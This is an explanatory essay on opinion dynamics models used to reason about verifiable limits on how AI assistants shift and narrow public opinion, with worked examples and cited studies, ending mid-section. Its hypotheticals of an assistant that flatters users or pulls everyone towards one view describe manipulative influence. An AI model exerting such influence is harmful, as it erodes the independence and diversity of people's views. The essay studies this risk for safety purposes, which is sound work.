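# Opinion dynamics models as a basis for limits on the collective influence of AI assistants

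## Why some effects of an AI assistant appear only across a population

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they listen to one another. Its models are equations that specify who hears whom and how much weight each person gives to what they hear, which makes it possible to work out where a whole group ends up. Social scientists have written such equations since the 1950s. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini is an unusual addition to them because a single system talks with hundreds of millions of people, mostly in private. Anyone who wants to limit its influence on public opinion needs a way to work out how individual conversations affect opinion across a population, and opinion dynamics is the obvious candidate.

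A small change in each person's opinion can produce a proportionally larger change in the spread of opinion across a group. Suppose five people hold opinions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a question, where 0 is against and 1 is in favour. Each discusses the question with the same assistant, which moves them a fifth of the way towards 0.5. Nobody moves by more than 0.08, and nobody changes sides. The mean stays at 0.5, so a poll that reported only the mean would show no change. But the variance, the usual measure of spread, falls from 0.080 to 0.051, a loss of more than a third. It is the average squared distance from the mean.

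Homogenization is a fall in the spread of opinions across a population. Polarization is the opposite problem, in which a population increasingly splits into groups with opinions that are far apart. A small change in the assistant is enough to cause polarization. For example, an assistant that flatters people could cause it by moving each person's opinion a fifth of the way towards whichever end of the scale they already lean to.

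| Starting opinion | After a pull towards 0.5 | After a pull towards the nearer end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mean: 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance: 0.080 | 0.051 | 0.098 |

Here the largest move is 0.06, smaller than before, and the mean again stays put. But the two people on each side have drawn closer together, while the gap between the sides has grown from 0.4 to 0.52. (Variance is a crude instrument for this. It rises whenever opinions spread out, whether or not they clump into camps, and statisticians have better measures.)

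Neither change is bad in itself. If the question is whether a common medicine is safe in pregnancy, and the evidence is good, we would hope for variance to fall. The fifth is also an invented number, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### What it takes to check a rule

A specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough that someone can check it. An example is "After each user has had one conversation, the variance of users' opinions must be at least 90% of what it was before." "The assistant should respect a diversity of views" is too vague to check. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. It requires a property (here, the 90% condition), a model of the world in which the property must hold, and a method of proof or test.

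In the model of the five people, everyone moves a fifth of the way to 0.5, and a line of algebra is enough to test the assistant. Each person's distance from 0.5 shrinks to 0.8 of its old value, so the variance shrinks to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its old value. The assistant therefore fails for any population whose members don't already all agree. If people in fact move only a fiftieth of the way, the variance shrinks only to 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96, of its old value, and the same assistant passes. The result depends on how far people actually move, which algebra can't establish.

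Most specifications for assistants need little of this apparatus. To check that an assistant never gives instructions for making a nerve agent, evaluators can collect its replies to many requests and read them, since the transcripts contain all the evidence. A rule about single replies would not catch homogenization, which appears only across a population.

Whether a conversation narrows or widens the spread of opinion in a population depends partly on the opinions of people who took no part in it. Suppose a conversation with an AI assistant moves one person's opinion from 0.3 to 0.34 and nobody else's opinion changes. If the five people in the group started at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the variance falls slightly, from 0.080 to 0.077. If the other four all started at 0.1, the same conversation raises the variance from 0.0064 to 0.0092. A rule about single replies has to treat the two cases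 alike, because the transcript and the effect on the user are identical.

A rule that no reply may change anyone's opinion at all would prevent the effect, but it would also stop an assistant from correcting a mistaken belief about tax law. A milder cap of, say, 0.01 per conversation might be reasonable, but justifying 0.01 rather than 0.05 would require a calculation about the population.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe the closely related mistake of concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contained no unacceptable replies. They call the wider habit "trajectory neglect". They draw a comparison with social media, where every post in a feed may be permissible while the feed as a whole stays narrow. Their position paper reports no new measurements, and they say that researchers can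 learn from social media which mechanisms to look for, but that it doesn't prove assistants do the same harm. Two of their cautions apply to any attempt to verify a collective rule. Because advice is often meant to change minds, an assessor has to name the adverse outcome before measuring anything. Simulated users can help to explore a pattern, but claims about what happens to people need evidence from people.

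### How small effects add up

Li and colleagues use "accumulative AI risk" for risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's interactions with AI. They argue that even modest effects can matter when they persist or extend across large populations. This covers two ways a small effect can become large, which are to recur with one user or to influence many users in the same direction. An effect can also spread from person to person without further use of the assistant.

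The effect of repetition is the easiest to work out. Suppose the five people have four more conversations on the same question, each with the same pull. The person who began at 0.1 moves to 0.18, then 0.24, and reaches about 0.37 after the fifth conversation. No single conversation moves anyone by more than 0.08, so all of them stay within a cap of 0.08 per conversation. Yet the variance falls to about 0.009, roughly a ninth of its starting value. Much of this accumulated change disappears if people drift back to their old views between conversations, as they may well do.

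Friar (2026) reports in *The Work Now Within Reach*, a statement from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that people on individual plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. Most of those messages presumably have nothing to do with contested opinions, so the figure shows only an opportunity for repeated influence.

It is harder to establish whether repeated use changes people, and the two trials that Li and colleagues discuss had different results. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, repeated interaction with a sycophantic AI (one that agrees with users unduly) affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their dealings with other people. In a four-week study by Fang and colleagues, the kind of chatbot use that researchers assigned made no significant difference to the outcomes they measured. People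 who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the researchers hadn't randomized the amount of use, so these people may have differed from the start. As Li and colleagues describe them, neither trial measured the spread of opinions.

The same lean across many users is a matter of reach, and the reach is now very large. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's Gemini app passed one billion users a month in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. (One can't add the two figures: they count over different periods, and many people use both.)

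The United States has better data on who these users are. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Only 13% get news from them. But six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so more people read AI-written answers than use chatbots.

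Use is also concentrated in a few assistants. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) puts use among American adults at 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot and 14% for Meta AI, with every other chatbot below 10%. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT and Gemini together received 80% of the prompts Americans sent to seven assistants in June 2026, though Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error.

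The example can use these shares. Suppose 44% of a large population with the same spread of views as the five people each have one conversation with the assistant that pulls them towards 0.5, while everyone else's views stay the same. The variance falls from 0.080 to about 0.067, or 16%, although most of the population never used the assistant. If only the 13% who get news from chatbots discuss the question with the assistant, the variance falls by about 5%. Both estimates assume that users hold the same range of views as non-users, which is doubtful because 57% of adults under 50 in the Pew survey use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over.

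People have always taken advice, so an assistant's influence should be compared with that of human advisers. Suppose each person in that large population instead had their own human adviser, who influenced them exactly as strongly as the assistant does, and that the advisers' views were as varied as everyone else's and unrelated to their clients'. After one conversation, the variance of opinions would be 0.054, close to the 0.051 produced by a single shared assistant, because any averaging narrows opinions at first.

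The difference appears over time. As people keep returning to their own advisers, each person drifts towards a different view, and the variance falls to about 0.040 before climbing back towards 0.080. With one shared assistant, everyone drifts towards the same view, and the variance keeps falling towards zero. Separate advisers who lean in opposite directions also offset each other's effect on the average opinion, but nothing offsets a shared assistant. If its view is 0.6, the average opinion moves towards 0.6 however many users there are.

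An assistant can also affect people who never use it, because its users influence others. Suppose one person's opinion moves from 0.3 to 0.34 after a conversation with an assistant. Ten friends who don't use it all start at 0.1, and each settles halfway between their own view and that person's. They end at 0.22, instead of the 0.20 they would have reached without the assistant. Each friend's shift of 0.02 is barely detectable, but the ten shifts add up to 0.20, five times the 0.04 that the assistant caused directly. An auditor who read every transcript would find only one conversation and a shift of 0.04.

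*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) describes in psychological terms how an assistant's influence can spread beyond its users. It distinguishes a micro level (one person and an assistant), a meso level (families, friends, colleagues) and a macro level (whole populations). In its example, an assistant makes one member of a household more certain about politics, and that person then lowers the standard of checking that the others think normal. People who don't use the assistant are exposed to its influence on habits of judgment as much as on opinions.

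The framework defines drift as a gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline towards a state that would not typically arise without the interaction. Identifying drift therefore requires a comparison with what would have happened without the interaction, which nobody can observe. The framework is a set of conjectures supported by individual cases. It does not estimate the size of the meso-level effect, and such an estimate would be very useful given that about half of American adults still do not use chatbots.

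### What opinion dynamics could contribute

The arithmetic about the ten friends is already a small opinion dynamics model, and the field began with something similar. In 1956 the social psychologist John French described groups in which each member repeatedly moves to the average of their own opinion and the opinions of those with power over them. In 1959 the mathematician Frank Harary gave conditions under which such a group becomes unanimous. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot generalized the idea in what is now called the DeGroot model, in which each person can repeatedly adopt any weighted average of the opinions they hear. Later models let people keep part of their starting view, as in the work of Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, or ignore views too far from their own.

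Researchers could add an assistant to models of this kind as one more source and estimate effects that no collection of transcripts can show. They could estimate how far a small shift in each user moves the population's settled opinion from where it would have been without the assistant, whether the spread of opinion shrinks permanently or recovers, and how much more a conversation matters when many others listen to the user. They could also run the calculation backwards, from a limit on the change in the population to the largest pull that a single conversation may have, which would give a basis for the cap of 0.01 or 0.05. The results depend on the weights, meaning how far people really move when an assistant or a friend disagrees with them.

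## Models in which people average the opinions they hear

The DeGroot model turns those weights into an equation. If xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j (or to themselves, when j is i), then person i's next opinion is

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

No weight is negative, and each person's weights sum to 1. If x(t) is the column of opinions at time t and W is the matrix of weights, called the influence matrix, then x(t+1) = W x(t). Row i of W contains the weights person i gives to each person's opinion, and column j contains the weights each person gives to person j's opinion.

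Take three people. Ana and Cara don't know each other, but both know Ben.

| Listener | Weight on Ana | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cara | Starting opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Cara | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

After one step, Ana is at 0.3, Cara is at 0.65, and Ben is at 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475. The gap between Ana and Cara halves at every step, from 0.7 to 0.35 to 0.175, and all three opinions converge to 0.475. The group's average therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.475 without any outside influence.

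### When a group reaches consensus

An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the lowest opinion in the group never falls and the highest never rises. The group may still not reach agreement if it contains two circles of people who never listen to each other, because each circle will settle on its own view.

Opinions may also fail to converge because of timing. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give the simplest case, in which two people each completely adopt the other's opinion at every step. If they start at 0.2 and 0.9, they swap the two numbers forever. More generally, convergence depends on cycles, which are chains of attention that lead back to where they began. If everyone in the group can reach everyone else through some chain of listeners, opinions converge from every starting point exactly when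 no whole number greater than 1 divides the lengths of all the cycles. The pair's only cycle has length 2, so the pair fails this condition.

A person who gives any weight to their own opinion forms a cycle of length 1, and one such person is enough to rule out endless oscillation in a connected group. A group can also reach agreement without such a person. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, the first person splits their attention between the other two, the second listens only to the first, and the third listens only to the second. The cycles have lengths 2 and 3, and the group eventually agrees. If the third person listens only to the first instead, every cycle has an even length and the opinions may never settle.

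Consensus is possible even when some people can't reach others. If Ben stopped listening to the others, Ana and Cara would still drift to his 0.4. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) gives the exact condition, which is that the network contains only one closed circle (people who all reach one another and listen to nobody outside) and that this circle has no fixed cycle. The five people who kept returning to one shared assistant met this condition, with the assistant as a sixth member who listened to nobody, so their views all moved toward its position. Consensus is impossible if two members hold different views and never change them, and someone who listens equally to both ends up halfway between them.

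We can also use the table of weights, W, to test whether a group will reach consensus. Each row of the matrix power Wᵗ gives the weight of every starting opinion in one person's opinion after t steps. The survey *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) credits Berger with the result that a group reaches consensus if and only if, for some t, Wᵗ has a column without zeros. This means that at least one person's starting opinion influences everyone's opinion after t steps. Ben's column in W is 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, so the condition already holds at t = 1 and the three people reach consensus.

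### How much each person counts

When a group reaches consensus, the rows of Wᵗ all converge to the same row, π = (π₁, …, πₙ). The consensus is then π₁x₁(0) + … + πₙxₙ(0), a weighted average of the starting opinions.

Golub and Jackson have a short argument for finding π. Imagine that we begin to watch the discussion one step late. We see x(1) = W x(0) as the starting opinions, but it is the same discussion and must reach the same consensus. So π applied to W x(0) must equal π applied to x(0), whatever x(0) was, and this is possible only if

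π = πW

Mathematicians call such a row a left eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 1. Requiring its entries to sum to 1 leaves only one solution. For person j, the equation is πⱼ = π₁w₁ⱼ + … + πₙwₙⱼ. Each person's influence is the sum, over their listeners, of the listener's influence times the weight that listener gives them. A person's influence therefore depends on who listens to them and on who listens to those listeners.

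For Ana the equation is π(Ana) = 0.5 π(Ana) + 0.25 π(Ben), so her influence is half of Ben's, and so is Cara's. Since the three influences sum to 1, Ana's is 0.25, Ben's is 0.5 and Cara's is 0.25. The consensus is therefore 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475. This is below the plain mean of 0.5 because Ben, whose opinion is 0.4, has as much influence as the other two together.

These figures depend on the exact weights, which researchers seldom know. If each of the three split their attention equally among everyone they hear, themselves included, as in French's model, the influence weights would be 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 by Proskurnikov and Tempo's calculation, and the consensus about 0.486. When all ties run both ways and everyone splits their attention equally, influence is simply proportional to the number of people each person hears, counting themselves. Someone who knows the network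 but not the weights can use that as a first guess. (The same influence weights determine whether the errors of a large crowd cancel out, which is Golub and Jackson's main subject.)

### Adding stubbornness

The DeGroot model nearly always ends in agreement, even though researchers have repeatedly found opposed camps in real communities. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson, whose own models had the same problem, wondered "what on earth one must assume" to produce such camps.

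Friedkin and Johnsen answered in the 1990s by giving each person a stubbornness λ between 0 and 1, which is the weight they keep on their own starting opinion at every step. The rest, 1 − λ, goes to the DeGroot average:

x(t+1) = Λx(0) + (I − Λ)W x(t)

Here Λ is a table with the stubbornness values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the same with ones on the diagonal. A person with λ = 0 follows the DeGroot rule, and a person with λ = 1 never moves. (Notation varies, and it is easy to read a result backwards. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) uses θ for stubbornness, while Proskurnikov and Tempo use λ for the opposite quantity, openness to influence.)

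To find where the group settles, we look for opinions x* that the rule leaves unchanged. Putting x* on both sides and solving gives

x* = V x(0), with V = (I − (I − Λ)W)⁻¹Λ

Each row of V sums to 1, so each person's final opinion is still a weighted average of the starting opinions. Unlike in the DeGroot model, the rows usually differ, so people end with different opinions.

This equilibrium exists, and the group reaches it from any starting point, if each person either has some stubbornness or listens, perhaps through a chain of others, to someone who does. Fixed cycles no longer matter, so the two people who swapped opinions forever settle at about 0.49 and 0.61 if each has λ = 0.3. The exceptions are groups that contain a circle of people who have no stubbornness and ignore everyone else. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) points out that such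 a circle follows the DeGroot model.

Here are Ana, Ben and Cara again, first without stubbornness and then with λ = 0.3 for each of them.

| Step | Ana, Ben, Cara with λ = 0 | Ana, Ben, Cara with λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200, 0.400, 0.900 | 0.200, 0.400, 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.300, 0.475, 0.650 | 0.270, 0.453, 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.388, 0.475, 0.563 | 0.313, 0.453, 0.682 |
| 3 | 0.431, 0.475, 0.519 | 0.328, 0.453, 0.667 |
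| End | 0.475, 0.475, 0.475 | 0.336, 0.453, 0.659 |

After three steps, the stubborn group's opinions have almost stopped changing, and further discussion won't close the gap of 0.32 between Ana and Cara. Discussion has still had a large effect, reducing the variance from 0.087 to 0.018.

Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2024), in *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds*, describe the equilibrium in terms of random walks, which makes it easier to see why disagreement lasts. A walk starts at Ana. At each step it stops with probability λ = 0.3, and otherwise it moves to someone the current person listens to (possibly that same person), chosen according to the current person's weights. Ana's settled opinion is the average, over many such walks, of the starting opinion of the person where the walk stops. A walk lasts only 2.3 moves on average, so most end close to where they began, and 56% of Ana's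 settled opinion comes from her own starting view, 35% from Ben's and 9% from Cara's. In the DeGroot model the walk never stops, and after enough moves its position no longer depends on where it started.

### The share of the outcome due to one person

An influence share is the fraction of a population's long-run average opinion that is due to one source. In the DeGroot model everyone ends at the same opinion, so person i's share is just πᵢ. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model people end at different opinions, each with its own mixture, so we average over them. Person i's share is the mean of column i of V:

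share of i = (V₁ᵢ + V₂ᵢ + … + Vₙᵢ) / n

The shares sum to 1 in both models. For the three people with λ = 0.3, they are 0.275, 0.45 and 0.275, so the long-run average is 0.275 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.275 × 0.9 = 0.4825. If Cara had started at 0.8 instead of 0.9, that average would have been about 0.03 lower (0.1 × 0.275). A share is the weight on a source's opinion, so a source with a large share changes nothing if the group would have reached the same opinion without it.

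When everyone is equally stubborn, the shares obey an equation much like the one for π:

share of j = λ/n + (1 − λ)(w₁ⱼ × share of 1 + … + wₙⱼ × share of n)

The first term is the same for everyone, and the second is larger for people with more influential listeners. This is the same formula as PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages, except that PageRank uses links instead of attention and sets λ to 0.15. As λ falls towards 0 the shares approach π, and as λ rises towards 1 they become equal.

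| Stubbornness of all three | Settled opinions (Ana, Ben, Cara) | Gap between Ana and Cara | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.475, 0.475, 0.475 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.419, 0.468, 0.546 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.336, 0.453, 0.659 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.258, 0.430, 0.783 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.200, 0.400, 0.900 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

Ben loses influence when everyone becomes more stubborn, but gains it when only he does. If his λ rises to 0.6 while the other two stay at 0.3, his share of influence rises from 0.45 to 0.60, though nobody listens to him more than before. At λ = 1, where he never changes his opinion, his share is 0.69. This result is relevant to any source that talks to everyone and never changes its position, as an AI assistant may.

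A seemingly minor assumption about stubbornness can also make everyone equally influential. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) uses a common version of the model in which ties are equally strong in both directions and a person's own starting opinion counts as one more contact. People with more contacts are then less stubborn, which exactly cancels the advantage of being well connected. Everyone's share is 1/n, and the group's mean opinion may move along the way but ends where it started. Ben, in the middle, would have the same share as Ana and Cara. I would check which version of the model produced a share before trusting it.

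Shares are also hard to calculate. Tian, Fontan and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks*, note that even one person's share depends on the whole table of weights and on everybody's stubbornness. They prove that people could work out their own shares by repeatedly exchanging estimates with those who listen to them, if they know how stubborn these listeners are and how much weight the listeners give them. But the proof only shows what is possible in principle, and somebody still has to measure the weights.

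### Why stubbornness makes outside influence fade

Suppose that a news story jolts the opinions of Ana, Ben and Cara in the middle of their discussion, but they remain attached to the same starting opinions. Compare each person with where they would have been without the story. At the next step the term Λx(0) is the same in both cases and cancels. What remains of each person's difference is 1 − λ times a weighted average of the differences at the step before. An average is never bigger than the biggest number in it, so the largest difference shrinks at every step to at most

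c = 1 − λ

of its previous size. (If people differ in stubbornness, the smallest λ sets c.) With λ = 0.3, c is 0.7, and after ten steps less than 3% of the jolt is left. Mathematicians call a rule that shrinks all distances in this way a contraction. It always has exactly one equilibrium, and the group approaches it from any state.

The same factor limits the effect of steady pressure. If an outside source shifts everyone's opinion by up to δ at every step, earlier shifts fade as new ones arrive, so the total can't exceed δ + cδ + c²δ + … = δ/(1 − c) = δ/λ. With λ = 0.3, a push of 0.01 per step therefore moves the group by at most about 0.033, however long it continues.

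None of this holds in the DeGroot model, where λ = 0, so c = 1 and distances need not shrink. For example, a group in which everyone starts at 0.3 stays there, and the same group starting at 0.6 stays there too, so the distance between them remains 0.3. The members of a DeGroot group do move closer to one another, but two possible histories of the group can stay apart permanently. A single push of 0.01 to everybody raises the consensus by 0.01 permanently, and a push of 0.01 at every step moves the group to the end of the scale. So whether small influences add up or level off depends on whether λ is above zero, and by how much.

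The factor c is a worst case because it leaves out the averaging among the three people, which also shrinks differences. Using c alone, we can guarantee that the stubborn group comes within 0.01 of its equilibrium after nine steps, but it takes only three. When some people have no stubbornness, c is 1 and we can't use it to show that the group settles, even if those people listen to stubborn friends and the group does settle.

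### What the models take for granted

Both models keep W fixed, which Golub and Jackson call rigid. They explain that if the starting opinions are independent estimates of some fact, with errors that follow a bell curve, a rational person would average them with suitable weights in the first round. But in the second round, part of what Ana hears from Ben is her own opinion, which she should discount. In the model, she gives Ben's opinion the same weight as before.

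People also change whom they listen to. *Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks*, by Jia, MirTabatabaei and colleagues, lets the weights change from one issue to the next, so that a person who had a lot of influence over the last question trusts themselves more on the following one. Changing the weights within a single discussion makes the mathematics much harder. For the DeGroot model, *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2018) reports that the range of opinions still never widens, but that mathematicians have found only sufficient conditions for convergence, not exact ones. A fixed weight is especially doubtful when the group includes an assistant, since people use ChatGPT more over time.

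Both models also deal with one question at a time, although opinions on different questions affect each other. Someone who changes their mind about whether a vaccine is safe will probably change it about whether schools should require it. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe an extension of the Friedkin-Johnsen model that adds a second table for the links between topics. The conditions for a stable equilibrium stay the same, but researchers have to estimate the second table as well.

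Finally, the model assumes that everyone hears what the others really think. Solomon Asch's experiments cast doubt on this. He asked people to match the lengths of lines in a room full of actors who had agreed to give the same wrong answer, and a substantial proportion of his subjects went along with them even when the right answer was obvious. Ristache and colleagues, like Chitra and Musco, deal with the problem by taking x(0) in the Friedkin-Johnsen model to be a private opinion that never changes and x(t) to be what the person expresses in company. The equations stay the same, but a fall in variance then means only that Ana and Cara have come to talk more alike, whereas on the first reading it means they have come to think more alike. An anonymous survey might distinguish the two cases, but a count of public posts would not.

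## Models in which people ignore, reject or copy one another

In bounded confidence models, people listen only to those whose opinions are within a distance ε (epsilon) of their own. A person at 0.4 with ε = 0.1 takes account of opinions from 0.3 to 0.5 and ignores the rest. In the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models, by contrast, the weight that one person gives another doesn't depend on how far apart their opinions are. Two groups of researchers independently presented bounded confidence models in 2000 (Lorenz 2007, *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*).

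The philosopher Rainer Hegselmann and the mathematician Ulrich Krause were thinking of experts who have to agree on an estimate. In their model, everyone moves at the same moment to the average of all the opinions within ε of their own, with their own included:

xᵢ(t+1) = average of all xⱼ(t) with |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε

This is the DeGroot model with a new influence matrix W at every step, because whom each person listens to changes as their opinions move closer together or further apart.

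Suppose ε is 0.22 and Dina is at 0.1, Emil at 0.2, Faye at 0.5 and Gus at 0.6. Emil and Faye are 0.3 apart, so they ignore each other. Dina and Emil meet at 0.15 and Faye and Gus at 0.55, and the two pairs then disagree permanently even though nobody is stubborn.

Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and their colleagues wanted to model conversations among farmers, which happen two at a time. In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, each step brings together two people chosen at random. If they are more than ε apart, nothing happens. Otherwise each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other, where μ is at most 0.5:

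xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)), and the same for j with i and j swapped

With μ = 0.5, both people move to the midpoint between their opinions. Their moves are always equal and opposite, so the population's mean opinion never changes. Because people meet in random order, two runs from the same starting opinions can end differently, whereas the Hegselmann-Krause model always gives the same result.

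### How ε sets the number of lasting groups

In both models, people end up in groups whose members all agree, and the groups' opinions are more than ε apart. A larger ε therefore leaves room for fewer groups on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, Hegselmann and Krause (2002) simulated 625 people with random starting opinions. The simulated people ended with 38 different opinions when ε was 0.01, two when it was 0.15, and one when it was 0.25. Hegselmann and Krause repeated the simulation 50 times for each of 40 values of ε, and every run with ε of 0.4 or more ended in agreement.

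They also explain how a group splits when it starts out as an unbroken chain, with each person within ε of the next. The most extreme people hear others on one side only, so they move inwards and pile up with their neighbours. These dense clusters then attract people from the thinly populated space between them, until a gap wider than ε opens. In the Hegselmann-Krause model such a gap never closes without outside help. The people at its two edges hear nobody beyond it, so they can only move further apart or stay put. (When the model covers several questions at once, separated groups can meet again.)

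A common rule of thumb is that the number of groups is about 1/(2ε), because each group absorbs people whose opinions are within about ε on either side. Proskurnikov and Tempo compare this rule with simulations of 100 people, using the same set of starting opinions in every run.

| ε | Groups expected from 1/(2ε) | Groups in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 7 |
| 0.06 | 8.3 | 8 |
| 0.11 | 4.5 | 3 |
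| 0.12 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1 |

The rule of thumb is roughly right, but greater openness doesn't always mean fewer groups. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.06, or from 0.11 to 0.12, adds a group.

### Adding a source that never changes its position

The four-person example can also include a source whose opinion is always 0.35, such as a newspaper with a fixed editorial line. Anyone whose opinion is within 0.22 of the source's counts it as one more neighbour.

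| Step | Dina, Emil, Faye, Gus without the source | With the source at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100, 0.200, 0.500, 0.600 | 0.100, 0.200, 0.500, 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.150, 0.150, 0.550, 0.550 | 0.150, 0.217, 0.483, 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.150, 0.150, 0.550, 0.550 | 0.239, 0.239, 0.461, 0.461 |
| 3 | 0.150, 0.150, 0.550, 0.550 | 0.276, 0.276, 0.424, 0.424 |
| 4 | 0.150, 0.150, 0.550, 0.550 | 0.350, 0.350, 0.350, 0.350 |

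In the first step only Emil and Faye hear the source, and each ends up less than 0.07 from where they would otherwise have been. Dina and Gus are too far away to hear it and move as they would have without it, but this brings them within reach of it. By the third step the two pairs are close enough to hear each other, and in the fourth all four people reach 0.35. The source has moved each person's final opinion by 0.2 and removed the disagreement, while the group's mean has stayed at 0.35 throughout.

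The effect is also permanent. If the source disappeared after the third step, the four would still agree at 0.35. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people would move back towards their original disagreement once the source had gone.

The final result depends heavily on where the source stands and how much it counts.

| Source | Where Dina, Emil, Faye and Gus settle |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15, 0.15, 0.55, 0.55 |
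| At 0.35 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 |
| At 0.41 | 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41 |
| At 0.43 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.43, 0.43 |
| At 0.41, counting as twenty neighbours | 0.15, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41 |

In the last row, the source is stronger but persuades fewer people, which is surprising. When it counts as one neighbour, Emil moves towards it slowly. The source is outside Dina's range at first, but she follows Emil until it is within her range. When the source counts as twenty neighbours, Emil goes from 0.2 to 0.39 in a single step. Dina has only reached 0.15, so he is now out of her range, and nobody is left to bring her closer.

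Hegselmann found the same effect on a larger scale in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (2014). He simulated 50 ordinary people and 1 to 50 radicals whose opinion is always 0.9. A charismatic leader who counts as ten people has the same effect as ten radicals. For some values of ε, adding radicals steadily reduces the number of people who end up at 0.9. For other values, a few radicals bring nobody to 0.9, a few more bring everybody there, and adding still more reduces the number again. Hegselmann ran each combination only once, from evenly spaced opinions, and cautions that random starting opinions might change the results.

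In *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups*, Hegselmann and Krause (2015) extend the analysis to any constant signal that people hear only if their opinions are near it, and again find that a more intense signal may have less effect. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe a variant in which some people give the signal a fixed weight however far away it is. These people all converge on the signal, and the others either join them or settle at least ε away from it.

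Competition between fixed sources makes the outcome even less predictable. *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics* (Glass and Glass, 2020) adds two stubborn groups to the Hegselmann-Krause model. The most successful group was often of intermediate size and moderately extreme. A small change in the settings could change which group won over all the ordinary people. *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence* (Zheng and Porter, 2026) adds media sources to the Deffuant-Weisbuch model and shows that a large cluster of people can drift together towards one source.

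### Choosing who meets whom

A system can also change the outcome without having any opinion of its own, by deciding which people hear each other. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, modify the Deffuant-Weisbuch model to imitate a platform that prefers to show people views like their own. Once the first person in a pair has been picked at random, the chance that a given other person will be the partner is proportional to

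(distance between their opinions)^(−γ)

where γ is the strength of the bias. Suppose someone at 0.5 could meet a person at 0.4 or a person at 0.1. With γ = 0 the chances are equal, as in the original model. With γ = 1 the nearer person has an 80% chance, and with γ = 1.6 about 90%.

In their simulations of 500 people, averaged over 100 runs, bias produced more opinion groups. With ε = 0.35, the original model ended in one group, but more groups began to appear once γ reached 1.3. With ε = 0.32, the average was close to two groups at γ = 1.6. Bias also increased the average distance between people's opinions.

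Even where people still reached agreement, it took much longer, because people who already nearly agree change little when they meet. At ε = 0.4, the number of meetings needed grew roughly like exp(γ^3.4), so it was about 50 times as large at γ = 1.5 as without bias. A real population might therefore look divided for years in conditions that would eventually lead to consensus. The simulations leave out the network of who knows whom, and Sîrbu and colleagues note that studies of real platforms conflict on whether such algorithms increase polarization.

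### Why the outcome can jump

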